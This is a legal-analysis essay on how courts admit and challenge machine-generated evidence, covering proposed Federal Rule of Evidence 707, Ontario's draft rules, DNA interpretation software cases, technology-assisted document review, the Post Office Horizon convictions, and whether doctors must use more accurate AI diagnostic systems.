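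In May 2026 Capra brought the committee three redrafts. The first required an expert to persuade the judge that the output was reliable. The third required her to appear at trial as well, so that the other side could cross-examine her, which would have left Rule 707 with almost nothing to do. Members preferred the second, a compromise that ordinarily requires an expert but lets the court rely on other proof "in exceptional circumstances". It differs from the published text in several ways:

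| | Text of August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" equivalent to expert testimony | Output of "artificial intelligence" equivalent to expert testimony |
| Need for an expert | None in the rule, though the committee's note warned that parties would struggle without one | An expert ordinarily, or other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts beyond reasonable dispute, which a judge may accept without proof |
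| Warning to the other side | Left to existing rules | Reasonable notice before the evidence comes in |

The redraft refers to a party "providing" an expert. Roth took this to mean that the expert need not always testify, since judges in *Daubert* hearings already accept written statements. A specialist could therefore satisfy the judge in writing before trial, and the jury might then see the output without the specialist ever appearing in front of them.

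The new definition may not end the argument about breadth. The committee took it from a 2020 statute, which defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A spreadsheet that adds up a prisoner's risk score would arguably qualify, though it only computes the kind of weighted sum that Meehl studied in the 1950s. Perhaps it should, since a bad formula can mislead a jury as easily as a bad neural network can, though the rule would then not really be about AI.

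### Why the committee stopped

The committee agreed that so much new text would need a second round of public comment, but decided not to start one. It unanimously postponed the matter to a fall conference with technical experts and practicing lawyers. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee, which supervises the federal rules committees, took no action on Rule 707 at its June meeting. No version can now take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

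The committee scheduled its fall meeting for October 15 in Boston. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the symposium was meant to decide whether the rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable as the technology changed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027. For now, federal courts have Rules 702 and 901, and any gap between them remains unfilled.

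### Systems that nobody can explain

The committee's draft note to proposed Rule 707 tells judges how to apply the rule, but has no legal force. In it, the committee wrote that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the party offering the output has not shown the method to be reliable, and exclude it. The party can avoid exclusion by showing through an expert how the developers trained the system, and by proving, for instance with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

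In practice the exception could matter more than the default, because large neural networks are ordinarily opaque. Developers write a training procedure, the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can trace a given answer through them all. The committee's description of opacity as something that "sometimes" happens when a machine learns to program itself is therefore not quite accurate. Many of the best diagnostic systems would start out excluded, and their admission would depend on the evidence about their error rates.

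A patient suing over a missed breast cancer might offer an AI system's reading of her old mammogram. Her expert cannot explain why the system marked that spot, but he can say which images the developers trained it on and how often it was right on several thousand other mammograms for which biopsies or later scans had shown whether cancer was present. Under the draft note, that could be enough. The redraft's text calls for an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", and the note makes sense only if an account of training and testing counts as that explanation.

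In the 2025 version, a party could overcome a machine's opacity by showing how it was trained and how rarely it erred. The redraft adds that the party would show this "through an expert". But elsewhere the new note still allows convincing validation tests to replace the expert in exceptional circumstances. It is unclear whether a party relying on an opaque system could ever use that exception.

The draft note also does not define a low rate of error, and the same rate can be low for one purpose and very high for another. Suppose tests show that a face-recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. If police compare one photograph with one suspect, a match is strong evidence. If they search 500,000 driver's license photographs, they should expect about 50 false matches. Even if the right person is among the results, each match has only about a 1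 in 51 chance of being him, absent other evidence. A judge can catch this problem by asking, as the draft note provides, whether anyone validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, since testing one pair of faces at a time is different from searching a database.

### Explanation or measured accuracy?

Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue in *Machines Like Me* (2024) that courts should admit evidence only from systems whose workings an expert can explain, from the general design to the conclusion in the case. *Daubert*, they argue, directs the judge to examine the method and not just the result. A judge who learns only that a neural network found a "match" has no method to examine and would have to take the match on trust. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reproduced parts of their article alongside work by its opponents.

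Researchers trained a system to identify horses in photographs, and it succeeded by detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. Another system learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Either system could score well in a test and then fail on ordinary photographs.

Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney take the other side in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025). They accept that no expert can say exactly how a generative model reaches its findings, but argue that satisfactory independent testing can make up for this. Testing and error rates are two of the five considerations in *Daubert*. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather fly in an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in one that has completed 100 flights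 but comes with no explanation.

The public comments divided along similar lines. Some commenters would always require an expert to lay the foundation. Others thought unbiased validation tests should be enough, and that a rule requiring an expert would become outdated if AI systems could one day validate themselves. Diana Kajtazovic, a lawyer, combined the two approaches by asking for expert testimony on the data behind a system and how often it errs.

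The horse example supports explanation less than it first appears to, because a test on photographs without copyright tags would also have exposed the fault, and would have measured how much accuracy the system lost. But the testers had no reason to try such photographs. Even a partial explanation of how a system works is valuable because it suggests which tests to run, but it can't replace them. The arson investigators could explain signs that turned out to be worthless, and the damages expert in *Jackson* fully understood his second tool.

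So measured accuracy seems the better ground for admission, provided the tests resemble the case, but that condition is hard to meet. Feigenson and Carney themselves found no published tests of generative models that would satisfy *Daubert*, and little independent evaluation of the AI programs already used in the justice system, partly because companies keep the code secret. American courts have already heard this argument about software that interprets DNA samples. Where only the developer has tested a program, the committee's default of exclusion seems sensible even to someone who doesn't think a program must explain its results.

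The default is harder to justify when independent tests exist and the alternative is a human expert. The committee compares an opaque system with a witness who testifies from experience and must explain how that experience leads to her conclusion. But she can do that with a plausible story, even if no one has measured how often she is right.

### Questioning a machine

Once a court admits machine evidence, the other side must have a way to challenge it. As Roth explains in *Machine Testimony* (2017), courts use the oath and cross-examination to find out whether a human witness is lying, confused or mistaken. A machine's output can also mislead a jury, because of bad design, bad input or careless operation, but the oath and cross-examination don't reveal these faults. Roth proposed other safeguards, including pretrial access to the program, rules for how people operate it, and in some cases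 a requirement of corroborating evidence.

In *Beyond the Witness* (2019), Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn argue that evidence law is too attached to witnesses. Much modern evidence, they say, comes from processes that work the same way each time, and these should be inspected and tested before trial. An opponent with access to a diagnostic system can run the same scan again, or change the patient's recorded age and see whether the diagnosis changes, but can't test a radiologist this way because she will remember her first answer.

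The draft note to Rule 707 goes partway in this direction. The judge would consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can access the system, what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output. At trial, the opposing party could offer its own data and experts or point to inconsistent outputs, much as lawyers use a witness's earlier statements against her. But a defendant who can't afford a specialist will get little from a right to examine the software.

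Because these substitutes may fail, the committee would also have judges consider cautioning the jury. Under the 2025 note, jurors would have been told not to assume that evidence is reliable "or unreliable" just because a machine produced it. The redraft omits "or unreliable", so the caution would no longer warn jurors against distrusting evidence just because it came from a machine, even if the system has proved more accurate than the experts it replaces.

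### Ontario's draft civil rules

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Ontario, like the United States, has been drafting rules that put the burden on the party offering the evidence, but its drafters did not start from the problem that there is no human expert to question.

In July 2025, a subcommittee under Justice Peter Lauwers of the Ontario Court of Appeal published four proposals, which the Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025) quotes in full. Anyone offering evidence from an AI system would have to identify the software and the categories of data used to train it, and show that its results were valid and reliable. Output that would count as expert evidence if a person gave it would also have to meet six requirements. Three come from *Mohan*,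 the leading Canadian case on experts: the evidence must be relevant, the court must need it, and no other rule may exclude it. The other three follow Rule 702(b) to (d) almost word for word, except that facts, methods and application must each be "valid" as well as reliable. The draft omits *Mohan*'s remaining requirement, a properly qualified expert.

The draft's six requirements would apply whether or not an expert presented the machine's output, while Rule 707 covers only output offered without an expert. A party would therefore gain nothing under the draft by not calling an expert. The draft also contains no presumption against systems that nobody can explain, though a judge could still decide that an unexplained method is not valid.

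The Law Commission, the province's law reform agency, supported the proposals but thought they needed many corrections. It thought the definition of AI, as technology that replicates human intelligence, was too narrow because it might not cover simpler tools such as risk scores. The American redraft is arguably too broad. The commission also observed that "valid" has no agreed meaning in this context. A system may work as its designers intended and still discriminate, and its results in a laboratory can differ greatly from its results in use. The commission's main worry was that a party without funds could be unable to challenge an opponent's AI evidence, however weak it was, so it asked for a rule that judges consider the effect on access to justice. Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes* reports that a Toronto lawyers' group doubted whether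 the province needed the new rules at all.

The subcommittee has since rewritten the draft, and Lauwers expected the revised text in November 2026. Under the new version, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, a court may require a party to disclose the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and evidence of validity and reliability. As the Law Commission had urged, the new version also gives priority to sampling bias, where the data do not represent the people concerned, and to discrimination that Ontario's human rights code forbids.

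Prompts have been the most difficult item. Lauwers gives the example of a dispute over an employee's work, in which one lawyer asks an AI system to compare the employee's productivity with that of her colleagues and another asks it to compare her *lack* of productivity. The answers will differ materially. But a prompt can reveal a lawyer's strategy, which solicitor-client privilege arguably protects. The draft therefore leaves disclosure to the judge, and Lauwers warns parties who withhold their prompts that "we may not admit the evidence". Rule 707's drafters paid less attention to prompts, though their wording limits what validation can prove. An error rate measured with neutral questions is poor evidence about the answer to a loaded one, so an opponent may need to see the prompt even when the system has an excellent record.

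## What happened when courts accepted earlier machines that beat experts?

Long before anyone drafted Rule 707, courts were relying on software that few people in the courtroom understood. American prosecutors have used programs to interpret DNA mixtures since at least 2009. Since 2012, judges have let litigants use software to find relevant documents, a job lawyers used to do by reading. Both kinds of program have outperformed people in tests. British courts also convicted hundreds of people based on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, without proof that it was accurate.

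### How software reads a DNA mixture

A forensic laboratory examines DNA at a fixed set of places, called loci, where people tend to differ. A person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent, and each allele appears as a peak on a chart. An analyst can read the chart by eye if the DNA came from one person, but if three people touched the same gun, their alleles overlap. Some alleles may not show up, stray DNA may add others, and the process used to copy the DNA leaves small false peaks beside the real ones.

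Analysts traditionally ignored every peak below a set height, which protects against false peaks but discards information. Two newer programs, TrueAllele (from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics) and STRmix (from a government institute in New Zealand), also use the faint peaks. The analyst enters the number of people she thinks contributed. The program tries a very large number of combinations of the contributors' alleles and calculates how well each would explain the chart. Using a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo, it returns more often to combinations that fit well, and it ends with a probability for each pair of alleles a contributor might have. It then compares these results with the suspect's DNA.

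The result is a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of getting this mixture if the suspect contributed to it, divided by the probability of getting it if an unrelated person contributed instead. Suppose the program gives a 60 percent probability that the unknown contributor has a certain pair of alleles at one locus. If the suspect has that pair and 2 percent of the population has it too, the ratio for that locus is 0.60 / 0.02, or 30. The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci because the loci are roughly independent. Fifteen loci like this one would give a 23-digit number.

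The odds that a suspect contributed DNA depend on the other evidence as well as the likelihood ratio, though people often mistake the ratio for those odds. Suppose the other evidence makes it a million to one against a man's DNA being on a gun, and the likelihood ratio is 49 million. The odds are then 49 to 1 in favor, which is strong but far from 49 million to 1. The ratio also doesn't show how the DNA got there.

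### *Wakefield* and *Gissantaner*

In 2010 someone strangled a man in his apartment with the cord of a guitar amplifier. John Wakefield admitted to three people that he had choked him. The New York State Police laboratory analyzed DNA from the scene, then sent its data to Cybergenetics. The New York Court of Appeals, in *People v Wakefield* (2022), set out both sets of results:

| Sample | Laboratory: chance that an unrelated person would fit | TrueAllele: likelihood ratio for Wakefield |
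|---|---|---|
| Shirt collar, back | 1 in 1,088 | 170 quintillion |
| Shirt collar, front | Too little data | 303 billion |
| Victim's forearm | 1 in 422 | 56.1 million |
| Amplifier cord | Too complex to compare | 5.88 billion |

The laboratory could use only four of the fifteen loci. TrueAllele's figures are far larger, but whether they are more accurate depends on how the program performs on mixtures whose contributors are known.

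The trial judge held a *Frye* hearing on whether specialists accepted TrueAllele's method. Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, described about 25 validation studies, most of which he had taken part in. Laboratories had carried out four of them independently. The state police ran two of these four, on mixtures of DNA from up to four people, and the program distinguished the true contributors from everyone else. The Court of Appeals upheld the judge's decision to admit the results, and accepted that TrueAllele got more information from the same data than human analysts did.

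The court took on trust the program's source code, about 170,000 lines of programmers' instructions that Cybergenetics kept secret. Wakefield argued that the code was his real accuser and that he had a constitutional right to confront it. The court replied that nobody can cross-examine source code, and that his lawyers had been able to question Perlin. Judge Jenny Rivera would have excluded the results because Perlin had taken part in every study in the prosecution's evidence, but she voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

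Wakefield's lawyers called no expert at the hearing. At trial they called a biology professor, who agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord but suggested that it might have got there indirectly. So the program's conclusion was probably right. The samples were also fairly easy, mostly mixtures of DNA from two people, one of them the victim, and the court acknowledged testimony that TrueAllele may be less reliable on more complex samples.

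Daniel Gissantaner's case was harder. Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest that belonged to his roommate, and the pistol had DNA from three people on it. STRmix attributed 7 percent of the DNA, about eight or nine cells, to a contributor who matched Gissantaner, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge appointed two experts and then excluded the DNA evidence. Her main concern, according to Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020), was that the state police laboratory had not properly tested its own copy of the program on mixtures this complex.

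The Sixth Circuit reversed the trial judge in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). The laboratory had in fact tested mixtures with even less DNA from the smallest contributor, though its summary left them out and its further data omitted the rate of false matches. The court also relied on a published study that compared STRmix's results with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. The program excluded 99.1 percent of them, and most of the false matches had low likelihood ratios.

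Some of the court's reasoning is less convincing. It held that the question under *Daubert* is whether a method can be tested, and that the jury should generally decide whether the testing was adequate. But many worthless methods can be tested. The evidence for STRmix is that it did well when people tested it. The court also accepted studies by the program's developers because peer reviewers had checked them, but reviewers normally read a study without repeating it.

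### The fight over source code

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to a revolver police found along his escape route. His lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining Perlin.

Cybergenetics offered an inspection on strict terms. An expert could read the code on the company's computer, under video surveillance, and take notes only by hand. He would automatically owe $1 million if he broke the agreement. Perlin himself estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through the code.

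In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered access to the program's code under a protective order. A defendant must first show a particular need for the code. The judge then considers how specific the request is, whether expert evidence supports it, and how to protect the company's secrets. Pickett met that test with a detailed statement from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed similar programs. The state's attorney general conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution.

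The court pointed to faults that outsiders had found in other programs when they saw the code. Reviewers found significant errors in a breathalyzer used by New Jersey police. Adams found that the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, New York City's own DNA program, did not carry out the methods described in its validation studies. The city had used the program in thousands of prosecutions. The court also mentioned errors in STRmix, but STRmix (2021) replied that several briefs supporting Pickett had misdescribed its software.

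Earlier courts had mostly sided with Cybergenetics. In 2012 a Pennsylvania court accepted Perlin's view that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code, and later courts repeated this view without examining it. According to Criminal Legal News, the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards".

Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that they cited a paper in which John Buckleton, the creator of STRmix, argues that testing normally reveals a fault first and reading the code then confirms it. His example is a "minor and largely innocuous" routine in New York City's program that testing had "rediscovered". "Rediscovered" suggests that someone had already found the routine another way, which weakens the example.

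The prosecutors were right that reading code can't replace testing, but the tests must cover the version that produced the evidence. Upturn, an organization that studies technology and justice, told the New Jersey court that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state had cited. New tests could address this without the company disclosing its code. Reading the code could still help testers decide what to test, and under a protective order, disclosure does the company fairly little harm.

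New Jersey's approach has not become the general rule. In March 2026 the Third Circuit, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), admitted TrueAllele's results about a gun and refused to order disclosure of the code. The defense had received other material, including the underlying algorithm and a record of changes and bug fixes, and could run the program on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Five unrelated programs had given similar results on the DNA in the case. One of Anderson's experts had seen the code under a protective order in an earlier prosecution but did not identify a specific fault in it.

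The government's expert put TrueAllele's false match rate at 0.005 percent, based on a study he had helped write, and estimated that human analysts make false matches 2 to 6 percent of the time. If the figures are comparable, the program is hundreds of times less likely to match the wrong person. For a match as strong as Anderson's, he estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion. No experiment could count errors that rare, so the figure depends on the statistical model being right. It also can't account for ordinary accidents, such as a technician swapping two samples, which surely happen more than once in 146 trillion cases.

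The programs also depend on the laboratory's data files. In August 2026 Forensic's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years* reported a weakness in the software that most American crime laboratories use to read DNA. Someone could have altered the software's output files almost undetectably. TrueAllele uses files of this type, and examining its source code would not reveal that someone had changed a file.

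A defendant's ability to challenge such programs has depended heavily on who helps him. Pickett had a public defender, an engineer and supporting briefs from several national organizations. His public defender, Tamar Lerer, later helped to challenge STRmix in a murder case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), but in March 2025 the Superior Court judge refused to exclude the program's results. The programs can also help defendants. More than 250 defense teams have used TrueAllele, according to testimony in Anderson's case, and the Sixth Circuit cited two men whom DNA software had helped to clear.

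### Finding documents in civil lawsuits

In a civil lawsuit, each side usually has to give the other its relevant documents, which can mean searching millions of emails. Lawyers long assumed that having people read every one was the most reliable method. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant. A program learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers correct it over several rounds.

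Researchers judge a search by two measures. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. *Precision* is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. A search that selects every document has perfect recall but very low precision.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared technology-assisted review with manual review, using data from a 2009 research exercise in which teams searched the same collection. Across five topics, two teams that used technology-assisted review averaged about 77 percent recall (the share of relevant documents they found) and 85 percent precision (the share of selected documents that were relevant). Human reviewers averaged about 59 percent recall and 32 percent precision. At these rates, in a collection with 1,000 relevant documents, the teams using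 the technology would select about 900 documents, of which 770 would be relevant, while the human reviewers would select more than 1,800, of which 590 would be relevant.

The study has the same weakness as many of the TrueAllele studies, because Cormack himself led one of the two teams, which came from his university, Waterloo. It also included only teams that had done well, so the results show what good technology-assisted review can achieve, not what an average product does. Lawyers did much of the work in these teams, so the study did not compare people with a machine working alone.

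Judges soon relied on the study. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case in New York, the parties had to search about three million emails. They agreed to use the technology but disagreed about how to use it. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved its use and cited the study. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, reproduces a passage in which he described the goal as higher recall and higher precision than another method, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

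The plaintiffs wanted Peck to test the software under Rule 702. He held that the rule governs the evidence a jury hears at trial, not how the parties search for documents. He relied instead on the design of the search. The employer would show the plaintiffs the documents it had used to train the program, except privileged ones, and at the end its lawyers would check a random sample of about 2,400 of the documents the program had rejected.

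Suppose a program selects 15,000 relevant documents and rejects a million others, and lawyers find 12 relevant documents in a random sample of 2,400 rejects. That is 0.5 percent, which suggests that the program missed about 5,000 relevant documents. Its recall, the share of relevant documents it found, is therefore about 15,000 out of 20,000, or 75 percent. This estimate doesn't require knowing how the program ranked the documents, but it does depend on lawyers labeling the sample correctly, and those lawyers work for the side that may prefer some documents to stay hidden.

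The English High Court approved the technology in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), where about three million documents remained after duplicates were removed. Master Matthews, the judge, noted that both sides agreed to its use, that reading everything would cost several million pounds, and that he had seen no evidence that the software was less accurate than people. He did not test the software himself. There was still time before the trial to use another method if it did badly.

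In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a former city employee suing for discrimination wanted the city to use technology-assisted review, but the city preferred keyword searches. Judge Peck thought technology-assisted review was cheaper, more efficient and better. He still refused to impose it, because the party that holds the documents is normally best placed to choose how to search them, and the law requires a reasonable search, not the best possible one. He added that it might one day be unreasonable to refuse the technology. Courts therefore treated statistical superiority as enough reason to permit a method, but not to require it.

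The parties in these lawsuits could negotiate over the search and inspect parts of it, but a criminal defendant may have less say. In August 2026 Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* reported on British reforms that give prosecutors AI tools for their own disclosure work. If such a tool misses a document that would clear the defendant, he may never learn that the document exists.

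### Horizon

Sub-postmasters, who run local post offices in Britain, had to cover any shortfall in their branch accounts. From around 2000 they kept those accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often treated the sub-postmaster as a thief.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party offering computer evidence in an English criminal court to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which had argued that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by entering the wrong data. Courts have since presumed that computers work properly, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

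Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 convictions of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years. That increase should have raised doubts about the new system, but each court saw only one defendant and one set of accounts. The Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, could see all the cases.

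The presumption was dangerous even though Horizon may well have been right most of the time. If 10,000 branches settled their accounts every month and the system created a false shortfall once in 1,000 settlements, there would be 120 false shortfalls a year. Prosecutors would see only the branches with shortfalls, so if real thefts were rare, false shortfalls could make up a large share of their cases.

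A sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had an expert at her trial in 2010, but he lacked full access to Fujitsu's records, so he could offer little more than hypotheses about what might have gone wrong. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

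The faults came out in a civil case. According to Computer Weekly, a High Court action by 555 former sub-postmasters over Horizon's reliability gave them the money and disclosure that individual defendants had lacked. The judge found in 2019 that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act.

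### Reforming the presumption

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about the presumption. EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarizes the ministry's proposals, under which any change would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as a text message. This distinction may be hard to draw, because a phone's camera also processes the picture it records.

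In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed the exercise as closed, with no published outcome. The presumption remains in force. A dispute has also arisen over Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office in June that there was a "clear case" for regarding the Capture convictions as unsafe.

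The Ministry of Justice doubts that the presumption was the main cause of the Horizon convictions. In its announcement, it blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of researchers who study AI in criminal justice, propose moving the burden to prosecutors and developers, because sub-postmasters had no realistic way to prove that Horizon was faulty.

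Misra's trial suggests that both are partly right. If the prosecution had had to prove that Horizon was reliable, it could have called the same engineer, and the jury might have believed him. But a judge could have asked for test results and error records, which the presumption made unnecessary.

The DNA programs were at least as hard for a jury to follow as Horizon, but judges had much better reasons to accept them because researchers had tested them on mixtures with known contributors. Horizon therefore doesn't show that courts should distrust every program they can't understand. The DNA cases also don't show that a defendant always needs the source code. Anderson's lawyers did without it, but they had a working copy of the program and a list of the bugs that Cybergenetics had fixed. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors in Horizon, but the sub-postmasters' lawyers obtained it only in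 the civil case, years after most of the convictions.

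## Must a doctor use, or follow, a more accurate machine?

In *Hyles*, Judge Peck would not make the city use the better search software, though he added that refusing it might one day be unreasonable. A patient who sues can ask a court to find that her doctor acted unreasonably by not using a more accurate machine, or by using one and then overruling it. The court could accept the first claim and reject the second, because a duty to consult a machine need not include a duty to follow it.

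A patient who sues her doctor for not using or following a more accurate machine has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care. Courts have mostly based that standard on what other doctors do, so she will struggle to win while few of them use the machine. But English and American judges have kept some power to decide that a whole profession's practice is out of date.

### When can a court overrule a profession?

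*Bolam* (1957) concerned a patient severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him relaxant drugs or held him down. Doctors differed on these precautions, so the court found no negligence. *Bolitho* (1997) concerned a child who died because nobody had inserted a breathing tube. The House of Lords also found no negligence, but it held that a judge may reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis. Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected experts to have weighed the risks and benefits of the practice they defended.

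In *Marriott* (1999), the court found a general practitioner negligent for not sending a man back to hospital after a head injury. Berz cites the case to show that judges will question a failure to use available diagnostic technology when even a small chance of serious harm makes that failure illogical. The same reasoning could apply to an AI reading of a scan, which may cost less than a hospital visit. But doctors may still disagree about the benefits of a new AI system, whereas hospital tests for head injuries were already routine.

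The leading American case is about a tugboat, the *T.J. Hooper*, which lost a barge in an Atlantic storm in 1928 because it had no working radio to receive the weather warnings. Tugs had no general custom of carrying one. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that the lack of a custom was no defense, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and a suitable radio was cheap.

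In *Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand turned the idea into a formula. It is negligent to omit a precaution if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. Suppose an AI reading costs $5 a scan and prevents one missed bleed in every 2,000 scans, and a missed bleed does $200,000 of harm on average. *PL* is then $100 a scan. If the system also raises 20 false alarms in those 2,000 scans, at $1,000 each, the burden rises from $5 to $15 a scan. That is still less than $100, so under the formula the hospital should buy the system.

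For a long time American courts did not hold doctors to this rule. A doctor could defend herself by showing that she followed medical custom, and many courts compared her only with doctors in similar places. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) traces how both protections weakened. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held that ophthalmologists should have given a patient under 40 a cheap pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people that young. Critics attacked the decision, and no other court followed it directly. But by 2009 almost half the states had stopped judging doctors by what most doctors do and instead judged them by what a reasonable doctor would do.

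In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a restatement of malpractice law that moves in the same direction. A restatement summarizes the law and recommends improvements, but it is not binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it. The standard in this one is the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", as quoted in Epocrates' *A new legal standard for medical negligence* (2025). According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, customary practice helps define this standard but does not determine it.

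The institute's page *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) includes a summary by Aaron, Robertson and colleagues from *JAMA*. They explain that a jury may override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards, and that the restatement embraces evidence-based guidelines. They also warn doctors that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice. A patient whose doctor ignored a better machine could therefore use the restatement to argue that the whole profession was too slow to adopt it, but she would still need experts to testify that competent doctors regard the machine as necessary.

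English lawyers have begun to discuss the same claim. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a nonbinding statement on liability for AI. One of its examples, which the law firm Mills & Reeve repeats, is a radiologist who fails to use a system that is highly effective at finding tumors and available at reasonable cost. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports that the test is whether a competent colleague of similar seniority or specialism would have used AI for the task. The answer would depend mostly on professional guidance and expert evidence.

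Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that the *Bolam* test will stay central. A radiologist who did not use a more accurate system would not be liable if a responsible body of colleagues also did not use it and had a logical reason. Doubts about how the system performs on local patients might be a logical reason, but having always managed without it would not.

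### From a better diagnosis to a shortage of experts

Froomkin and colleagues predicted that American law would go beyond permitting such claims and push doctors out of diagnosis altogether, which they thought could make medicine worse.

One argument starts with a system that makes fewer errors of one kind than doctors do and no more of the other kind, so nobody has to trade missed tumors against false alarms. On this argument, courts would soon treat using the system as the standard of care, as they eventually did with X-rays. In 1910 a Washington State court declined to treat failure to take an X-ray as negligence in itself, but by 1961 the duty to X-ray an injury was established. Software could spread faster, because a clinic can send its scans to a computer elsewhere and the program exposes the patient to no new physical danger. At first the standard might be a doctor together with a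 machine, but once the doctor no longer improved the results, the machine alone would be enough.

Overruling the machine would then become a legal risk. If the patient came to harm, her lawyer could show that the machine had a better record than the doctor and had given the right answer. A doctor who followed the machine when it was wrong would be much harder to sue, because she would have done what the standard required. Insurers would therefore discourage overrides.

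Hospitals would also want to save money, which they could do only by employing fewer diagnosticians. Those who remained would each check more cases. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that an overloaded doctor would catch subtle errors, though she would still be legally responsible for them. Students would avoid the specialty, and its skills would decline. The early evidence they cite is mixed. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of AI discouraged many students from radiology, but in 2017–18 American radiology programs drew their highest share of applicants since 2010.

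The last part of the argument is that losing human experts could make it harder to train new machines. Developers train a tumor detector on scans that expert radiologists have labeled. If someone invents a sharper scanner, the developers need a new set of labeled images, and by then there may be few experts left to label them. Sometimes an old system can label them instead. A clinic can photograph the same mole with an old and a new camera, use the old system to diagnose the old camera's picture, and attach that diagnosis to the new camera's picture. But doing this with CT scans would expose many patients to extra radiation.

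The danger grows if machines choose treatments too. If a system always recommends a drug for a certain cancer, doctors collect no new data on radiation therapy, so nobody learns that it would have worked better for some patients. The records would increasingly consist of the machine's own decisions and their results. Froomkin and colleagues worry that people would then have no sound basis for believing that the machines were still good, or still improving, though they do not say that the machines must get worse. They therefore want the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

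The history of electronic fetal monitoring, which they also recount, makes this worry more credible. Early studies suggested that monitoring babies' heartbeats during labor would halve deaths, cerebral palsy and intellectual disability. Later studies cast doubt on those benefits, but juries kept finding against doctors, and hospitals still used the monitors in about 85 percent of American births. A diagnostic system could likewise remain compulsory after a software update or a change in patients had removed its advantage.

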